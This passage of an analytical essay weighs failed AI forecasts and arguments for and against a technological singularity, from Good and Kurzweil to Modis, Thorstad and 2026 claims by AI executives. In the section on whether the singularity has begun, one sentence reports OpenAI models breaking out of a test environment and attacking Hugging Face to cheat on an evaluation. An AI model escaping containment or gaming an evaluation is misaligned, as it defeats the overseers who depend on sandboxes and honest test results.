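Good gave only a probability of more than one half, so a single miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Moravec's forecasts depended heavily on how he converted computing power into intelligence. He estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of ten trillion operations a second. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million, and by about 2020 an ordinary graphics card could match it. He was right about hardware, but nobody in 2003 knew how to program human-level AI on such a machine. Either his figure for the brain was too low or the software was harder to develop than the hardware.

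In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger set of forecasts. They separated predictions about when AI would arrive from other types, such as plans for building it, and found 95 that gave a usable date. More than a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the forecast. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and forecasts whose dates had not yet passed looked much like those that had already failed. They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it.

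Forecasts that always put AI about twenty years away contain almost no information about when it will arrive. But this pattern doesn't show that the latest forecasts are wrong, because people who said "twenty years" in every decade would eventually be right. The collection also includes only the statements the researchers could find, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Kurzweil is partly an exception, because he has kept to 2029 since 1999 while the time remaining has shrunk from thirty years to three.

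In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet a combined $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. The test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is whether a machine can pass as human in a written conversation. Under the agreed rules, three judges each interview the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people.

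Kapor can't win before the deadline, and Kurzweil can win only if a computer passes the test under those rules. The best-known success so far was in a much easier version. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then say which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The bet's two-hour interviews give judges far more chances to find a weakness, and those judges also know that they are deciding a well-publicised contest.

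## What do failed predictions show about the singularity?

Failed predictions count heavily against the methods that produced them and against forecasters who keep moving their dates, but only weakly against the singularity itself. They count more against versions of the idea that derive a date from past trends than against versions that don't.

### Jetpacks and domed cities

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of the argument in 2008, in a special report on the singularity by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It can be set out in steps:

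1. Futurists of his childhood imagined domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars.
2. None of these arrived.
3. So the ability to picture a future is no evidence that it will happen.
4. Believers in the singularity have nothing better than such a picture.
5. So there is no reason to expect a singularity.

The first three steps are sound, and they count against using vivid imagination to make forecasts. The fourth is false, because Good offered a mechanism and Kurzweil offered a trend. A critic has to show what is wrong with each.

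Pinker listed only failures, so his list can't show that most grand visions fail or that the singularity probably will. Somebody else could list Moon landings, video calls and pocket computers. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 are a fairer sample. About 20% of their computing and communications forecasts failed, compared with over 50% of those in other fields, and the singularity involves both groups. Some visions also failed for reasons that have no obvious counterpart in AI. The Bell Rocket Belt of 1961 could fly for only about 20 seconds, and domed cities solved no problem that people would pay to solve.

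Pinker's other objection, that raw processing power is not "pixie dust", is stronger and doesn't depend on the failed prediction of jetpacks. Moravec's hardware forecast came true, but the hardware didn't produce the intelligence he expected.

A predicted technology can also arrive late. In *If You Insist*, Pinker (2009) named "meat grown in dishes" as a revolution that never happened. Four years later, Dutch researchers served a hamburger made from cultured cells, and a restaurant in Singapore began selling cultured chicken in 2020. The technology now exists, but cultured meat is still a tiny part of the market, so the revolution hasn't happened.

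### How much does a missed date count?

A missed date is some evidence that an event will never happen. Suppose that in 1985 somebody gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of never arriving and spread the other 50% evenly over the next sixty years. By 2025, forty of those years had passed without it, which left only a third of the second 50%, or about 17%. Dividing the 50% for "never" by the remaining total of 67% gives a 75% chance of "never". If the same person had spread the second 50% over two hundred years, the chance of "never" would have risen only to 56%.

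The fact that the event has not happened therefore counts most against people who were confident that it would come soon. The calculation considers no other evidence. Including progress in AI since 1985 would move the estimate in the opposite direction, perhaps by more.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

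### Forecasters who keep moving the date

The second argument is easy to make against Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by 2025. When it didn't, he changed the date to 2026. A critic might reason that Musk has been wrong about AGI before, that people with such records are unreliable, and that AGI is therefore not close.

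Musk's failed forecasts of AGI "next year" don't show that AGI is far away. A forecast of "next year" repeated every year carries no information, just like forecasts that always put AI twenty years away, so a listener should ignore it and look at other evidence. It would be evidence against AGI arriving soon only if Musk were more likely to say "next year" when AGI was far away.

Missed dates count against a method when several people have used it and failed. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general law of acceleration, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Stine used transport speeds and got 1982, and von Foerster used population and got 2026. All three extended an accelerating curve to the point where it became vertical. Their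 failures are a good reason to distrust the next date derived this way, even if it comes from someone who has never made a forecast before.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, raised a different suspicion in his column *In the Year 9595*. He distrusts anyone who expects the most important event in history to occur in their own lifetime, because no generation should assume that it is special. This is a fair reason to start out doubtful, but good evidence could outweigh it, because some generation has to live through any event that happens, and about 7% of all the people ever born are alive now.

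### Does every exponential level off?

Modis's argument is more ambitious, because he concludes that no singularity can happen. His simplest version, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, runs as follows:

1. Every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve.
2. A process that has reached less than 10% of its ceiling can't affect society very seriously, just as rabbits can still destroy a seedling below a tenth of a tree's full height.
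3. Beyond about 13% of the ceiling, the curve falls noticeably below the exponential. (At 13%, the exponential is 1/0.87 times as high, a gap of 15%.)
4. So a trend that still looks exponential and is starting to seem explosive has reached between 10% and 13% of its ceiling.
5. It can therefore grow only another seven- to tenfold.

The second step is the weakest. A technology's effect on society depends on what it can do, not on how close it is to its ceiling. The rule has also failed since Modis proposed it. Nvidia's largest chip in 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and each half of its 2024 B200 has 104 billion, about 15 times as many. If the computing power used in the largest AI training runs rose 4.5-fold a year, it grew by a factor of roughly 70 million over the same twelve years. Much of that growth came from higher spending, but Modis's rule has no exception for spending.

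He acknowledges that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, but argues that periods of slow growth separate the curves, which would delay a singularity without preventing one.

A 2012 book printed a longer version, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, with responses from Kurzweil and Vinge. Modis cited car accidents, AIDS cases and US economic output as examples of exponential growth that had slowed. Kurzweil objected that none of these is an information technology, and that he had described the same S-curves himself. He calculated that the laws of physics allow computing per dollar to improve by a factor of trillions. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean the improvement will be fast. He also wrote that growth in computing per dollar had not slowed, although for ordinary processors it had slowed sharply by then.

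Vinge's response was shorter and better. He asked how much computing and what software a superhuman intelligence would need, and whether progress would get that far. A ceiling prevents the singularity only if it is too low. Suppose that machine ability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 1,000 times as high as human ability. When the machines match people, they are at 0.1% of the ceiling, and growth is still almost exactly exponential. Ten doublings later they are about 500 times as able as people, and only then does growth slow markedly. Even Modis's own factor of seven would be enough for superhuman AI if machines were already close to human level. (These figures only illustrate the logic, because nobody has a unit for "times as able".)

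The argument from logistic curves therefore counts against infinite growth, which hardly anyone predicts, and against extending an exponential indefinitely, but not against the singularity itself.

### Three versions of the singularity

These arguments have mixed results because people use "singularity" to mean several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who was then a prominent advocate of the singularity, separated three of them and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

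| Version and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim | What missed dates count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | The strong claim itself |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than people will make the future far stranger | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Estimates of when it will begin |
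| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size | Estimates of when it will begin |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future is still predictable and that progress continues at its old pace. The second and third strong claims contradict these assumptions.

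The strong claim about an intelligence explosion is that it would work like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to k others on average, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. With k at 0.9, the total is 10 and the process dies out. With k at 1 or above, it continues until something outside the process, such as a physical limit, reduces k. This calculation does not require an earlier exponential trend.

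Critics often reject all three versions after refuting only the first. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), for example, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the singularity as the idea of exponential growth taken "to its logical conclusion". An objection to exponential growth counts against Kurzweil's version, but Good's could still be true. To show that it's likely, its supporters still need evidence that k would exceed 1 and stay there.

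### Who has to provide the evidence?

David Thorstad, the philosopher who used falling research productivity to question the singularity, thinks supporters have not met this demand. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. Supporters therefore need strong evidence, and he thinks two leading philosophers offer too little.

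David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that this single example comes from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

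Nick Bostrom used a simple model:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed to add one *unit* of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, difficulty must have been inversely proportional to capacity. Once machines supply the effort, it rises with their intelligence. The rate of improvement is then proportional to intelligence squared, so growth is hyperbolic.

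Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since research on chips rose 18-fold. He is right, but allowing for the extra research lowers the exponent in Bostrom's model only from 2 to about 1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic. Thorstad's case then depends on his other premise, that intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts. If it rose as fast, he notes, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent since 1972. Intelligence has no unit, so nobody can check that figure, although it sounds absurd.

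The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who started at 20% to about 71%. Fisher and Severini think that disputes about transformative AI stem largely from these starting points, which reflect people's views of history more than their technical knowledge. They place the heaviest burden of proof on those who call a transformation inevitable.

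Confident sceptics also bear a burden of proof. Thorstad's arguments justify withholding belief in a singularity until better evidence appears, but not his remark that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial".

### Critics who were wrong

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. The computer Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Levy was right about the ten years, but his win did not show that computers would never play well enough to beat him.

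The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched even at the time. Deep Blue, which proved Hofstadter wrong, could only play chess. He had underestimated specialised machines, but his error is also a warning to believers in the singularity, because a machine can pass a famous test without the broader ability people thought the test required.

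According to Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, Hofstadter once said he was glad that AI had a very long way to go, and he considered Kurzweil's vision a pessimistic view of the human mind. By 2023 he had changed his view. He told Kim in the interview *Doug Hofstadter* that he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He said that watching them improve had been traumatic and that he now feared they would soon eclipse people. Asked how soon, he said part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

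By the standard that critics apply to Kurzweil, Hofstadter's old timescale was badly wrong and his new one deserves little trust. His change of mind is notable because it went against his hopes and his published views, but he was reacting to systems that anyone can examine. In remarks that The Decoder (2023) published, he also called it a deep mistake to treat those systems as reliable authorities about the world.

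Other sceptical forecasts are still open. Shermer (2012) put human-level AI centuries away. When *IEEE Spectrum* asked a group of technologists in 2017 when computers would match the brain, one answered 2029 and another "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017). These answers are so far apart that at least one must be far off. A forecast of "centuries" needs as much evidence as one that names a year, though the forecaster runs much less risk of embarrassment because nobody alive today will be able to check it.

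In a shorter-term example, Modis wrote in his 2012 chapter that the internet was a trend that had run its course for the time being, because the number of users had stopped growing. That number has since risen from roughly 2.4 billion to about 6 billion. If Kurzweil's failed dates are a reason to dismiss him, this error counts against Modis too.

### Has the singularity already begun?

In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Musk said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return (LaPresse, 2026). Weeks later he saw its "very early stages" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026). He repeated the claim in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an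 evaluation. Altman made a similar announcement that week. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity".

Claims about the singularity have been based on things with little in common, including a network of bots, a security breach and a forecast of abundance. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk never define the term and that Musk was already making such claims in 2017. Altman's meaning is at least clearer. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Altman expects a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, while Kurzweil described an unmistakable break.

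Definitions differ so much that the same facts can satisfy one and fail another.

| Definition | Source | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation of machines designs a smarter one within weeks or days, and economic growth explodes | *IEEE Spectrum*, 2008 | No |
| People multiply their intelligence by merging with machines | Kurzweil | No |
| Machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control | Vinge, as critics summarise him | No sign of a runaway process |
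| Machines begin to accelerate their own development | Axios, 2026 | Probably |
| AI gradually transforms life as new abilities become routine | Altman | Arguably, but with no clear starting point |

The first definition comes from *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the special report that included Pinker's argument. The fourth comes from Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. METR's findings at Anthropic are the main reason to think AI now meets that definition, but Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres.

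Whenever the first definition in the table is met, the looser fourth definition is met too, but the reverse isn't true, so a prediction that uses the fourth is at least as likely to come true. However, less follows from meeting the fourth. Machines that speed up their own development might go on to transform the economy within months, or they might give researchers a single boost that levels off. An executive who claims success under the fourth definition therefore can't also claim the consequences of the first, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has not come true early.

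Some critics have moved the definition in the other direction. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney point out that a model's internal numbers stay fixed while people use it, so it can't make itself smarter, and that each improvement still needs a training run that people start. The need for people to start each run is an important objection, but the fixed numbers aren't, because Good required only that machines design better machines, and a model that helps to build its successor does that. Riemer and Peter also say that asking whether AI is more intelligent than people makes no sense, since each is better at different things. If so, nobody can apply the part of their test that requires machines to surpass people, and that part can't show that Altman is wrong.

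Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's argument includes neither condition, and the machines in it could design their successors while following human instructions.

Bostrom takes a position between the two camps. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in systems that still can't learn continually from experience. He adds that somebody falling past the event horizon of a large black hole notices nothing. If the singularity is like that, only measurements can help us tell whether it has begun, because neither a feeling that life is still normal nor an executive's feeling that it has started is evidence.

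### Terms that would settle it

Public bets force people to choose measurements. In early 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 if AI seriously disrupted the US economy by February 2029. precariatmusings, in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, lists some of the conditions that deBoer counted as normal:

- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
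- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35% since February 2026.
- Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean.

Alexander expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought its economic effects would take a few more years, so he offered to make the same bet for 2036.

These thresholds are extreme. US unemployment last exceeded 18% in the 1930s, and the second condition allows for the loss of nearly 8 million jobs, so DeBoer could win even if AI changed the economy a great deal. The terms also measure disruption to work, which could happen without AI improving itself. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories, meanwhile, might take years to affect employment. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor has the same limitation, since a computer could pass their Turing test without being able to design a better computer.

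Each version of the singularity needs its own test, with a deadline and a judge chosen in advance.

| Version | Measure | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Years for computing per dollar to double | Doubling times keep shrinking from today's two to three years | They stay the same or lengthen |
| Intelligence explosion | Time between equal gains on a fixed scale of AI ability, once AI does most of the research | Each gain takes less time than the last, without faster growth in computing power | The intervals stay the same or lengthen |
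| Event horizon | Accuracy of forecasts made a year ahead, on similar questions each year | Accuracy falls towards chance as AI improves | Accuracy holds steady or rises |
| The strict definition of 2008 | Time between generations of AI, and growth in world output | New generations within weeks, and growth above Nordhaus's 20% a year | Neither happens by the deadline |

The second test is the hardest to run. The parties would have to agree on the scale in advance, because otherwise a developer could choose one on which the intervals shrink. They would also need access to unreleased models, which so far only the companies and a few outside evaluators have had.
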